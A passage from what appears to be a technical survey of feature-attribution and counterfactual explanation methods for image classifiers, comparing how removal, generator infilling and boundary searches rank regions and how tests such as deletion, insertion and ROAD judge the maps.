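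where c is the class and a generator draws the filling x̂ᵣ to suit the visible pixels. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of staying visible. It draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, and adjusts the probabilities so that as few pixels as possible keep the class score high. The final probabilities are the region map, which takes about a minute per image.

If replacing the removed pixels produces a realistic image that the classifier labels differently, that image is a counterfactual, and the mask shows where it differs from the original.

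Chang and colleagues compared six fillings on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, using two measures for which lower is better. The box error is how often a box around the map fails to match the labelled object. The saliency metric crops the image to that box and enlarges the crop. Its score is lower when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it.

| Filling | Box error | Saliency metric |
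|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Strongest generator | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest generator came last on box error and first on the other measure. Chang and colleagues explain that its maps keep only a few informative pixels, so they needn't fill a box drawn around the whole object. Box error is a poor guide in any case, because a fixed box in the centre of every image had a box error of 46.9 per cent.

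Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well different fillings remove an object. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs. A classifier that had recognised 92.3 per cent of the originals still gave the correct species for 26.4 per cent after blurring, 13.3 per cent after greying out, 8.9 per cent after infilling and 4.4 per cent after filling with noise. Noise lowered accuracy the most, but it leaves an obviously unnatural patch. The classifier may have identified some species after infilling from the habitat, which infilling preserves.

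The objection to using a generator is that the explanation then depends partly on how the generator tends to fill in images. Agarwal and Nguyen's generator filled in the background convincingly where a bird had been removed. When they kept the bird and replaced the background, as FIDO's search requires, the generator added feathers and beaks to the scenery. Chang and colleagues had chosen that search because the opposite one, for a small region whose replacement lowers the score, produced more adversarial artefacts. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) replaces no more than half the image, because beyond that its generator often produces the other class simply by adding another object.

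Chang and colleagues accept that their method is only as good as its generator and expect it to improve as generators do. Better generators should get rid of the stray feathers, but they won't help with a case that Picard and colleagues raise, in which a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Infilling the dog adds more snow. When the snow itself is infilled, the generator replaces it with more snow, and a better generator would restore it more faithfully, so the score stays the same and the snow appears unimportant.

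In the three-region example, natural pictures obey strict rules, so a perfect generator can reconstruct any single hidden region exactly from the other two, and all three losses are zero. If regions 1 and 3 are hidden together, region 2 doesn't determine them. The brightness of region 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, and if all values are equally likely, the average score is 7 × 0.5 − 3.5 = 0. Hiding the pair therefore loses the entire score of 3.5, although hiding either region alone loses nothing.

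Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to handle absent features. A method can set them to reference values regardless of the rest of the input, or it can average over the values that fit the visible features. The two agree in general only if the features are independent. The second option gives Shapley values of 1.75 for regions 1 and 3 and zero for region 2. The fourth region from the earlier example always matches region 3 and has a weight of zero. If we add it, seeing any one of regions 1, 3 and 4 is enough to infer the other two, so each gets 3.5 / 3, or about 1.17. Region 4 gets a third of the credit even though the classifier ignores it, because the generator can use it to infer regions 1 and 3.

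Infilling has spread despite these problems. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that use it to remove tumours or replace lesions with healthy tissue. The generator in such studies must have learned what healthy tissue looks like, and a systematic error in what it learned would appear in the explanation as importance.

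### What boundary methods choose instead

Searching for the smallest change that flips the prediction requires no replacement value and no generator. It also gives region 3 the credit it deserves, even though that region is black. But boundary methods still support Sarpong and Commey's central claim that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", because their results depend on how the size of a change is measured and on the units in which the image is stored. The choice of size measure alone can make a map flat or concentrate it on one region.

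Suppose the file records region 2 in units four times as large, so that its brightness of 4 becomes 1. The weights are then (3, 4, −2), because one unit of region 2 now counts for four. Their squares add up to 29, and the smallest change is

−(3.5 / 29) × (3, 4, −2) = (−0.36, −0.48, +0.24).

Region 2 used to change least and now changes most. Converting back to the old units only widens its lead, to −1.93. The order has gone from 1, 3, 2 to 2, 1, 3, although the classifier gives every picture the same score as before. Blacking out the regions still lowers the score by 3, 4 and 0, because changing the units doesn't change which colour is black. In ordinary photographs the colour channels have similar ranges, so this matters little, but it matters more when an input combines different quantities, such as several types of scan or a person's age and income.

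The answer also depends on the search procedure, since DeepFool altered the wrong region in the two-region picture. Running several attacks and keeping the closest result helps, but the user still has to choose the attacks.

A boundary method needs a baseline if it divides the score among the pixels. BIG uses the boundary point it has found, which has the advantage that the baseline comes from the classifier and the search, so the user doesn't have to pick a colour. The point (0.25, 3.75, 0.5) meets two of Geiger and colleagues' three conditions, because it has a neutral score and lies close to the original, but it fails the third because it is not a plausible picture.

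Boundary points can therefore be off-distribution too. A search changes the image far less than a black square does, so it is less likely to make the classifier label a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. But the user chooses where to put a black square, whereas the search follows the direction that changes the score most easily, and in a deep network that direction often leads away from natural images.

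## Sufficient, flipping and duplicated evidence

The three families can select different regions even when they use the same replacement value and the same measure of size. For example, two pictures each have two regions, a and b, both with brightness 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding a region sets its brightness to 0, and the label is A when the score is positive.

In the first picture, the score is max(a, b) − 0.5, so either bright region is enough for the label A, and the two regions are duplicated evidence. In the second picture, the score is min(a, b) − 0.5, so A needs both regions. The score is 0.5 in both pictures.

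| | Either is enough (max) | Both are needed (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Score lost when region a is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Score lost when region b is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest change to the boundary (a, b) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0) or (0, −0.5) |
| Shapley values (a, b) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Hiding one region at a time identifies neither region as important in the first picture and both as important in the second. The smallest change that flips the prediction must dim both regions in the first picture but only one in the second, where the choice of region is arbitrary because dimming either is enough.

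Shapley values, which average a region's credit over all orders of appearance, are the same for both pictures. In the first picture, a region adds 1 to the score if it appears first and nothing if it appears second. In the second picture, the reverse is true, so the average is 0.5 in both. If a and b always match in natural pictures, the plausible alternative is also the same for both, because the nearest plausible picture on the boundary is (0.5, 0.5).

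### Two roles and how they are related

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give exact definitions of the two roles. Let x be the picture, S a set of regions, and z any other picture. Then:

- S is a sufficient region if label(x on S, z elsewhere) = label(x) for every z.
- S is a flipping region if label(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ label(x) for at least one z.

Such a region is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same property. In the max picture, {a} and {b} are minimal sufficient regions and {a, b} is the only minimal flipping region. In the min picture, these roles are swapped.

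If we measure a change by the number of regions it alters, the smallest change that flips the prediction alters exactly the smallest flipping region. The smallest change by straight-line distance can alter more regions, as it did in the three-region picture.

The two roles determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that the minimal flipping sets are the minimal sets that share at least one region with every sufficient set, and that the same holds with the roles exchanged. The proof uses a result from the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems, but a direct argument is short:

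1. If S is sufficient, no change outside S can flip the label. Every flipping set therefore contains some region of S.
2. Suppose a set F shares a region with every sufficient set. The regions outside F share nothing with F, so they are not sufficient. Some change inside F must then flip the label.

In the max picture, {a} and {b} are each sufficient, and only {a, b} intersects both. In the min picture, only {a, b} is sufficient, and {a} and {b} each intersect it.

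The duality also helps check a list of explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues use a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "reads" for a short text if the thread is new or the author is known. They give {short, new} as the only minimal sufficient set for a short text in a new thread by a known author. If it were the only one, changing the thread alone would flip the prediction, but the tree still predicts "reads" for a short follow-up by a known author. The missing set is {short, known}. The minimal flipping sets are {length} and {thread, author}.

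An earlier paper, *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), describes a case of heavily duplicated evidence in a trained network. They trained networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, with every pixel either black or white. For one image of a 5, they let 20 pixels vary and kept the rest fixed. A single black pixel among the 20 was enough to keep the label 5, and the label became 6 only when all 20 were white, so changing any one of them alone would not have changed the label.

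### What a region may change into

The definitions let a region take any value, whereas removal allows only one replacement and a counterfactual method allows only plausible content. This choice changes the answer for the three-region picture, (1, 4, 0) with score 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ − 3.5, if brightness can go up to 4:

| What the varied regions may become | Minimal sufficient regions | Minimal flipping regions |
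|---|---|---|
| Black | {2} | {2} |
| Any brightness | {2, 3} | {2}, {3} |
| Whatever occurs in natural pictures | {1}, {3} | {1, 3} |

If black is the only replacement, region 2 alone is enough to keep the label, because 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If replacements can have any brightness, region 3 must also stay dark. In natural pictures, region 2 never varies and regions 1 and 3 determine each other, so fixing either one fixes the whole picture. This makes regions 1 and 3 duplicated evidence, even though the classifier gives them separate weights.

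Region 1 has no role in the first two rows, although it came first in the smallest change. It can flip or secure the label only together with a region that could do so without Region 1.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

For a neural network, finding the smallest flipping region is NP-hard, and finding the smallest sufficient region is even harder. The strict definition of sufficiency also tends to give very large regions, because the label must stay the same for all possible values of the other features, including unrealistic ones. Researchers therefore often require only that the label stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features come from realistic data.

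Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem remains hard under this relaxation. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a minimal region of this kind for a single prediction of a neural network, even when the data are a fixed list of examples. Nor can one guarantee a region within a bounded factor of the smallest possible size, even when the list contains only one example.

A minimal explanation is easier to compute for a classifier's overall behaviour than for a single prediction. For a single prediction, keeping another feature fixed can lower the probability that the label survives. Averaged over all inputs, that probability cannot fall when another feature is fixed, so an algorithm can start with every feature and drop them one by one, as long as the average stays at or above δ, and the result is minimal. Overall explanations are less helpful for photographs, because the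 same set of pixel positions would have to serve every image, even though a dog can appear in a different place in each one.

### Removing segments until the label flips

Methods for images settle for approximate searches. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, look for small flipping regions with a method called SEDC:

1. Divide the image into segments, as LIME does, and choose a replacement, such as the image's mean colour.
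2. Replace each segment by itself. Stop if the label flips.
3. Otherwise, take the set of segments whose replacement lowered the class score most, and try adding each of the remaining segments to it.
4. Repeat the third step until the label flips.

For a photograph of a chihuahua with 37 segments, replacing two segments near the nose changed the label to French bulldog.

SEDC's result is a set of segments with a definite size, unlike a region map. Vermeire and Martens ran SEDC on 100 photographs of cats, then removed the same number of the segments that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. The label flipped in 48.7 per cent of cases for LIME and 61.9 per cent for SHAP. Removing the highest-contributing segments together therefore often fails to flip the label, whereas removing SEDC's segments always flips it by construction. SEDC took 2.8 seconds on average, against 26 for LIME and 35 for SHAP.

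The search is greedy, so it can include unnecessary segments. Vermeire and Martens checked every smaller subset for the same 100 photographs. They found a smaller flipping region in two cases and none in 96. In the other two, they ran out of time, since a region of 23 segments has more than eight million subsets.

Duplicated evidence is hard for SEDC because the search relies on drops in the score. In the max picture, removing either region alone doesn't lower the score, so the first round gives no guidance on what to remove next. If a photograph with 37 segments contained three perfect copies of the evidence, the search might have to try many of the 7,770 possible triples. Copies in real photographs are rarely perfect, and a small drop is enough to guide the search. Still, Vermeire and Martens report that SEDC becomes slow when evidence is abundant and scattered across the image.

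A second version, SEDC-T, removes segments until the label changes to one the user has chosen. Applied to 2,121 misclassified photographs with the correct label as the target, it succeeded within 15 seconds for 86 per cent of them. In a photograph of a beacon that the network had labelled "missile", it removed a patch of cloud that resembled an exhaust plume. Many of the failures were photographs of a computer mouse on a desk that the network had labelled "desk", which was also a reasonable label.

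### Overdetermined X-rays

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough. The standard example is a firing squad whose shots all hit at once. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, look for this in images. Their method, CLEAR Image, generates a healthy version of a diseased X-ray, cuts both into the same segments, and swaps segments between them. It then fits the equation

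probability of disease = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + Σ bᵢ)),

where the sum covers the segments that still come from the diseased X-ray.

In one X-ray, the constant b₀ was −4.9, which gives the fully healthy version a probability of about 0.01. Adding segment 9, which had a weight of 11.7, raises the sum in the exponent to 6.8 and the probability to 0.999. Segment 11 alone was also enough to exceed 0.99. A plain sum of contributions, like the one LIME fits, cannot represent this, because two segments that each add 0.98 would bring the probability to almost 2.

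The search for a sufficient segment starts with the healthy version of the X-ray and adds diseased segments, while the search for a flipping set starts with the diseased X-ray and replaces segments with healthy ones. In the same X-ray, four segments had to be replaced before the label became "healthy".

White and colleagues tested 95 X-rays with fluid around the lungs. These are the numbers of segments they had to replace to flip the label:

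| Segments replaced | Share of X-rays |
|---|---|
| One | 17% |
| Two | 30% |
| Three | 24% |
| Four | 24% |
| No flip with up to four | 5% |

Hiding one segment at a time would therefore have flipped the label in about one X-ray in six. By the paper's definition, 17 per cent of the X-rays were overdetermined, meaning at least two segments could each push the probability above 0.99 without the other. More X-rays than that needed several replacements to flip the label, because a segment can help to keep the label without being enough for it.

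They also tested the method on drawings labelled by a known rule. A drawing counted as diseased if it contained a square and also either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse. In the drawing they show, the fitted equation recovered this rule. Removing the square is enough to flip the label, but the triangle and the thin lines must both be removed to flip it, like the thread and the author in the reading example.

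The method derives sufficient segments from the fitted equation, so a poor fit would produce wrong answers. White and colleagues report low errors. A more serious limit is that their generator changed only the lungs, so the experiment could not have detected a hospital's marker outside the lungs that duplicated the evidence inside them.

### Regions that both keep and flip the label

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, combine the two roles by calling a region complete if the classifier keeps its label when everything else is masked and changes it when only that region is masked. Their algorithm ranks the pixels by estimated influence. It then goes down the ranking, adding each pixel to a blank image and masking it in the original, until the classifier gives the original label to the filled-in image but not to the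 masked one. The algorithm took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and MobileNet, and 16 on Swin-T, a transformer.

A sufficient region can be very small and leave the classifier with almost no confidence. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient region kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04, which can still be the highest among 1,000 classes. The complete region raised the confidence to about 0.76, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler had to add more pixels, which they call adjustment pixels, to bring the confidence back down to exactly 0.6. The region then covered 82 per cent of the photograph.

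The size of the regions depended on both the network and the ranking. With Kelly and Chockler's own ranking tool, ReX, the sufficient regions were small for ResNet50 and Swin-T and larger for MobileNet. ResNet50 also had the smallest complete regions. These are the average sizes for three rankings, as a share of the image:

| Ranking | Sufficient region | Complete region with the original confidence |
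|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin-T | 59% |

The size of the sufficient regions varies far more between rankings than the size of the complete regions with the original confidence. These sizes are upper limits, because a better ranking could give a smaller region.

They also depend on masking everything else with a single value, which is a much weaker test than the formal definition requires. ResNet50 predicted "ladybug" from one small set of pixels on a blank background, but switched to "eft", a young newt, when 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph were added. It predicted "ladybug" again for the full photograph. In such a network, the duality can fail under a single replacement value, and a sufficient region may share no pixels with a flipping region. Kelly and Chockler prove that the two must overlap if, once the network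 predicts the label, revealing more of the image never changes it.

This matters for an example in *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining time-series classifiers. In a recording of a heart attack, one segment shows the decisive sign and another shows a pattern that often accompanies it. Ma and colleagues suppose that either segment alone preserves the prediction, but that only masking the decisive one flips it. If the accompanying segment were sufficient whatever the rest of the recording contained, masking the decisive segment could not flip the prediction. The example therefore works only for a classifier like the one in the newt example, where the accompanying segment is sufficient on an otherwise blank recording but not when more of the real recording is present.

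The proposed remedy, TimePNS, first learns a mask that preserves the prediction. It then changes hidden factors in a learned model of the recording, measures how far each change lowers the predicted class's score, and uses these drops to filter out segments that the prediction does not need. If the evidence is truly duplicated, such a filter could discard both copies, because the prediction holds when only one is missing.

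### Looking for what is absent

Removing a feature can show that a prediction depends on the absence of another feature only if the replacement happens to add that other feature. Dhurandhar and colleagues search for such absences directly. Their method looks for the smallest addition that would change the label, and also for a minimal set of present pixels that is enough for the current label.

In the three-region picture, region 2 is enough on a black background, and brightening region 3 by just over 1.75 is the smallest single-region addition that changes the label. Neither part is a complete explanation. Region 2 stops being enough if region 1 goes dark and region 3 rises above 0.25. Together, the two parts identify the strictly sufficient set {2, 3}, in which region 2 must stay bright and region 3 must stay dark. The handwritten 5 combines absent and duplicated evidence, since the strokes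 are white and the label stays the same as long as any one of the 20 pixels is empty.

Vermeire and Martens object that the pixel sets this method finds can be tiny or hard to interpret, and that adding pixels is harder to define for colour photographs.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish explanations that name something present in the input ("if it were not the case that E") from those that name something absent ("if it were the case that E"). They call the second kind sufficient reasons, because the new values are sufficient for a different decision. They show that almost all existing counterfactual methods give the second kind in its weakest form, where the new values change the decision for this input but might not do so for another.

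Their example is a classifier that suggests an outing. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would suggest the mountains. But liking skiing does not always rule out the cinema, because on a mild day the classifier suggests the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing.

Amgoud and Cooper also criticise flipping regions as Ignatiev and colleagues define them. Such a region guarantees that some change to it would flip the label, without identifying which one, and Amgoud and Cooper consider this useless to a person. They propose a stricter rule, under which every way of changing all the named features must alter the decision. For the mild day with a friend who likes climbing, "mild" passes, since both other temperatures lead to a different outing. For the freezing day with the friend who likes reading, no set of features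 passes. They prove that no method can always return an answer while following this rule and naming only features of the input.

The strict rule would almost never be satisfied for photographs, because brightening each pixel by one invisible step already counts as changing it. The loose and strict versions agree when every feature has only two possible values, such as visible and hidden. One advantage of a fixed replacement value is therefore that it makes clear which change flips the label.

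### Whether highly ranked features are necessary or sufficient

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest play either role. They used three sets of tabular data about incomes and loans, with 200 inputs from each, and two counterfactual search methods. One was Wachter's, and the other, DiCE, looks for several alternatives that differ from one another. For each of the top three features they measured:

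- **Necessity:** how often the search flips the prediction when it may change only this feature.
- **Sufficiency:** how much less often the search succeeds when it may change everything except this feature.

On the German-Credit data, which has 20 features, the necessity of the top three never exceeded 50 per cent and was often below 30. Changing the features outside the top three flipped the prediction almost every time. On the LendingClub data, LIME ranked the lender's own loan grade first for 98 per cent of inputs and SHAP ranked it first for 73 per cent. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to find one counterfactual. Sufficiency was below 20 per cent for the loan grade and close to zero on the other two data sets.

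Some of this comes from the test's design. The German-Credit comparison sets one feature against 17, which together have far more ways to flip a prediction. The researchers also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per input, while a feature with two possible values can supply only one.

We should also expect this low sufficiency from a correct ranking. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "yes" when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, with all three features equal to 1. No single feature is sufficient, since even x₁ needs x₂ or x₃ to reach the threshold. If removed features are replaced with zero, the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which correctly rank x₁ first. The results are better evidence against assuming that the most important feature is enough to decide the prediction than against the rankings themselves. Necessity did mostly follow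 the rankings, with higher-ranked features flipping the prediction more often.

Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by counting how often each one changes across counterfactuals. These counts can distinguish the two pictures from the start of this section. Every minimal counterfactual for the max picture changes both regions, so each region scores 1. For the min picture, each region scores 0.5 if the search changes one region as often as the other. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, a frequency-based ranking is equivalent to Shapley values. Under those conditions, the counts lose their advantage over Shapley values.

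On German-Credit, the number of times DiCE changed each feature had a correlation below 0.25 with the scores from both LIME and SHAP. The two features that DiCE changed most often, for 98 per cent of inputs, ranked 13th and 18th in LIME. The disagreement was larger for a classifier that uses more than 200 features to predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. DiCE ranked the triage features highest, LIME the patient's main complaint, and SHAP demographic features such as age.

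## Whether any test can say which region map is right

A region map depends on the family of method, the replacement value and the measure of size, so researchers need a way to judge which maps are good. Zhang and Günther note that no metric for this is universally accepted. The most common are the deletion and insertion tests. In the version Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE, deletion blackens the top-ranked pixels step by step, while insertion starts with a blurred image and restores those pixels step by step. Each score is the label's average probability over the steps, also called the area under the curve, so a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

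The three families each ranked the regions of the three-region picture, (1, 4, 0), in a different order, and we can give all three orders the same tests. Deleting to black in removal's order, 2, 1, 3, takes the score from 3.5 to −0.5, −3.5 and −3.5, an average of −2.5 after the three steps. A second deletion test takes its replacement values from (0.5, 4, 1), the nearest plausible picture on the boundary. A third test finds the smallest change that reaches the boundary when only the top region may change, then the top two, then all three, and averages the lengths. (Here brightness may go below zero, since region 1 could not flip the label alone otherwise.) Lower is better in every column:

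| Order of importance | Deletion to black | Deletion to the plausible picture | Smallest change within the top regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (smallest change) | −0.83 | 0.67 | 1.02 |
| 2, 1, 3 (removal) | −2.50 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| 3, 1, 2 (plausible alternative) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.22 |

Each order wins the test that makes the same kind of change as the method behind it.

### What the shape of a hole gives away

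Some researchers retrain the classifier during a deletion test, so that images with holes are no longer off-distribution. They remove the pixels the map ranks highest from every image, train a new network on what remains, and measure its accuracy. If those pixels held the evidence, the new network should do badly.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the new network can learn the class from the holes left by removed pixels. Suppose the two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right", and a map marks the object correctly. Removing the object leaves a hole in the same place, so the new network stays accurate and the map gets a bad score. To measure this effect, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which show which pixels were selected but not their values. On CIFAR-10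 it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for a network trained on whole images.

Their correction, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones have 1/12 each. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

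Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed replacement colour and retraining, and 0.61 with ROAD's filling. With ROAD's filling, retraining also barely changed the rankings, and skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

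ROAD is still in use. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) uses it to score nine methods on satellite images of burn scars, and the two removal orders give exactly the same ranking. But the differences between the second and sixth places are within the reported variability. The paper says ROAD reduces some removal artefacts but does not eliminate them all. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a map changed its ROAD score, usually by lowering the classifier's accuracy. Blurring adds no information about the classifier, so the score still depends partly on the shape of the mask, although smoothing a noisy map could also improve the order in which it ranks pixels.

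### Overlap with the object

Comparing a map with a box or outline around the object requires no removal, but the classifier may rely on something other than the object, as with the disease outlines in medical scans. *ViG-Bias* (2024) examined a classifier that was supposed to recognise blond hair but had learned a spurious link with the face. On images where this link did not hold, its Grad-CAM maps tended to overlap the face more than the hair. A test that measured overlap with the hair would give those maps a low score, even though they revealed the classifier's fault.

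*ShapBPT* (2026) removes this uncertainty by replacing the classifier with a formula. If G is the object's outline and S the visible part of the image, the score is

|S ∩ G| / |G|,

the share of the object that is visible. The outline is then the right answer by construction, and the paper uses it to compare ways of dividing 574 photographs into regions. But a method that does well on this formula may still fail on a deep network, where pixels interact.

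### The smallest flip inside a region

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, wanted a test with no replacement value. They define Robustness-S, for a set of features S, as the size of the smallest flipping change confined to S:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) and δ = 0 outside S.

If S holds the features that matter, a small change to them should be enough to flip the prediction, so a low value is better. The second measure allows changes only to the features outside S, so a high value is better. The two measures are graded versions of the flipping and sufficient regions in the last section, since they record how large a change is needed to flip the prediction. Hsieh and colleagues estimate both with projected gradient descent, so every figure is an upper bound on the smallest change needed.

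They also designed a method, Greedy-AS, that searches for the set with the best value:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Draw random groups from the features not yet chosen, 5,000 groups in all. Add each group to the set in turn and measure the smallest flipping change.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts this size from the features in the group. A feature's coefficient estimates its average effect in combination with others.
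4. Add the 5 per cent of features with the best coefficients, and repeat from the second step.

The regression is essential. A simpler search that tried features one at a time scored 58.45 on ImageNet, worse than a random order at 56.11, although it was minimising the quantity that the test measures. The simpler search misses features that do little alone but may do a lot together with others. A single regression without the repeated steps scored 47.07.

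Hsieh and colleagues' main comparison used a ResNet classifier and 100 ImageNet photographs. They took the top 5 to 45 per cent of the features in each method's ranking, in steps of 5, and summarised the results as the area under the curve. They also ran deletion and insertion tests with random replacement values. "Leave-one-out" removes one feature at a time, and the optimised mask is Fong and Vedaldi's.

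| Method | Change confined to top features (lower is better) | Change confined to the rest (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 43.97 | 31.62 | 219.52 | 183.66 |
| Gradient | 45.53 | 27.13 | 276.78 | 86.16 |
| Wachter counterfactual | 46.10 | 27.12 | 281.12 | 97.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.28 | 26.01 | 256.51 | 109.94 |
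| Random order | 56.11 | 17.98 | 314.82 | 31.73 |
| Leave-one-out | 58.46 | 22.29 | 290.10 | 63.90 |
| SHAP | 60.02 | 18.25 | 143.27 | 28.06 |
| Optimised mask | 158.01 | 21.56 | 615.13 | 135.98 |

All three removal methods did worse than a random order on the first measure. Greedy-AS came first, but its leads over the gradient and the Wachter counterfactual were not statistically significant. The Wachter counterfactual is closely related to the boundary search, but had an added limit on how many features it could change. It uses no generator, so the study did not test the realistic images that defenders of counterfactuals now prefer.

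SHAP won the deletion test by a wide margin but came last on insertion, below the random order, so which method looks best depends on the test. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's deletion score comes from adversarial artefacts, because its ImageNet maps looked noisy.

### The same maps with another replacement value

The blind spot for regions that match their replacement value affects deletion and insertion too, as Hsieh and colleagues prove. They then repeated both tests with replacement values from 0 to 1. The pattern is clearest for handwritten digits, where 0 is black and 1 is white. SHAP and leave-one-out had used 0 as their own replacement value when they made the maps. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

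| Replacement value in the test | SHAP | Leave-one-out | Wachter counterfactual | Greedy-AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 66 | 120 | 841 | 252 |
| 0.25 | 116 | 205 | 354 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 271 | 425 | 91 | 156 |
| 0.75 | 482 | 712 | 89 | 177 |
| 1 (white) | 648 | 957 | 101 | 224 |

The maps are the same in every row. When the test turns pixels black, SHAP has the best score of all nine methods and the Wachter counterfactual has the worst, behind a random order at 453. When the test turns pixels white, the counterfactual has the best score and SHAP's is worse than random. A white digit loses its strokes when pixels turn black and gains new ones when they turn white, so the two tests measure the effects of different features. A high score under the method's own replacement value is therefore little more than a check that the method's calculations are correct.

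Greedy-AS is the most stable of the four. Hsieh and colleagues describe it as consistently among the top methods, but it ranked sixth of nine on deletion to black.

Its first place on Robustness-S is equally circular, as they acknowledge. Its insertion results are better evidence, since it was not built for that test. They argue that if even the worst small change to the other features cannot flip the label, other changes to them should not either. This holds only for changes no larger than those the attack considered, and turning a pixel from black to white can be a far larger change.

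They also compared the explanations with human judgments. Thirty people with a computer science background marked the most relevant words in sentences that a text classifier had labelled by topic. Greedy-AS's top words matched theirs with an average precision of 0.76, against 0.71 for the gradient, 0.67 for the counterfactual and 0.64 for SHAP. Such a match is evidence that an explanation is right only if the classifier uses the words a person would, and the explanation is supposed to show whether it does. Greedy-AS is also much slower than the gradient, taking 136 seconds for an ImageNet photograph instead of 0.02.

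### Maps trained on the test itself

If deletion and insertion scores measure the quality of a map, one could optimise them directly, without a theory. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to take the classifier's internal features as input and output a map. In training, the method picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels that rank highest in the map, and fills the rest with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the second network, but not the classifier, to raise the probability of the original label. Once trained on 10,000 photographs, the second network produces a map for a new image in one pass.

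The comparison subtracts each method's deletion score from its insertion score, so higher is better:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |

Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. It took about 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took almost 13. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes fails because it predicts each map without testing it on the image, whereas most of the other methods work directly on the classifier's output for that image.

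Ra-NEM's training is a sensible way to get a ranking of pixels that keeps the label with as few of them as possible. Ra-NEM's high score shows that this training worked, but it is not independent evidence that the maps are faithful. The result also weakens the case for other methods, because designers who choose between versions of a method by insertion score are optimising the same target more slowly. FAMPE's choice of α for each image was an example.

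Møller and colleagues also measured how much of an image had to be blacked out, starting with the top-ranked pixels, before ResNet50 changed its label. The share was 16.8 per cent for Ra-NEM, 24.2 for RISE and 31.3 for integrated gradients. This is another deletion test, and black is one of the fillings used in training. When they scrambled the classifier's weights, the maps changed almost completely. They take this as proof that the second network has not simply learned to outline objects, but a network that outlined objects from the classifier's features would also change its output once those features were scrambled.

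A single ranking of pixels may not be able to give the best set at every size, because the best set of n pixels would always have to lie inside the best set of n + 1. Møller and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many models. Real networks can be quite irregular. In Kelly and Chockler's example, the classification changed from ladybug to newt when more of the photograph was shown.

### A feature that cancels noise

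Another approach is to build a problem whose answer is known in advance. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use one with two features. The class z is +1 or −1. Feature 1 contains the class plus some disturbance η, and feature 2 contains only the disturbance:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η.

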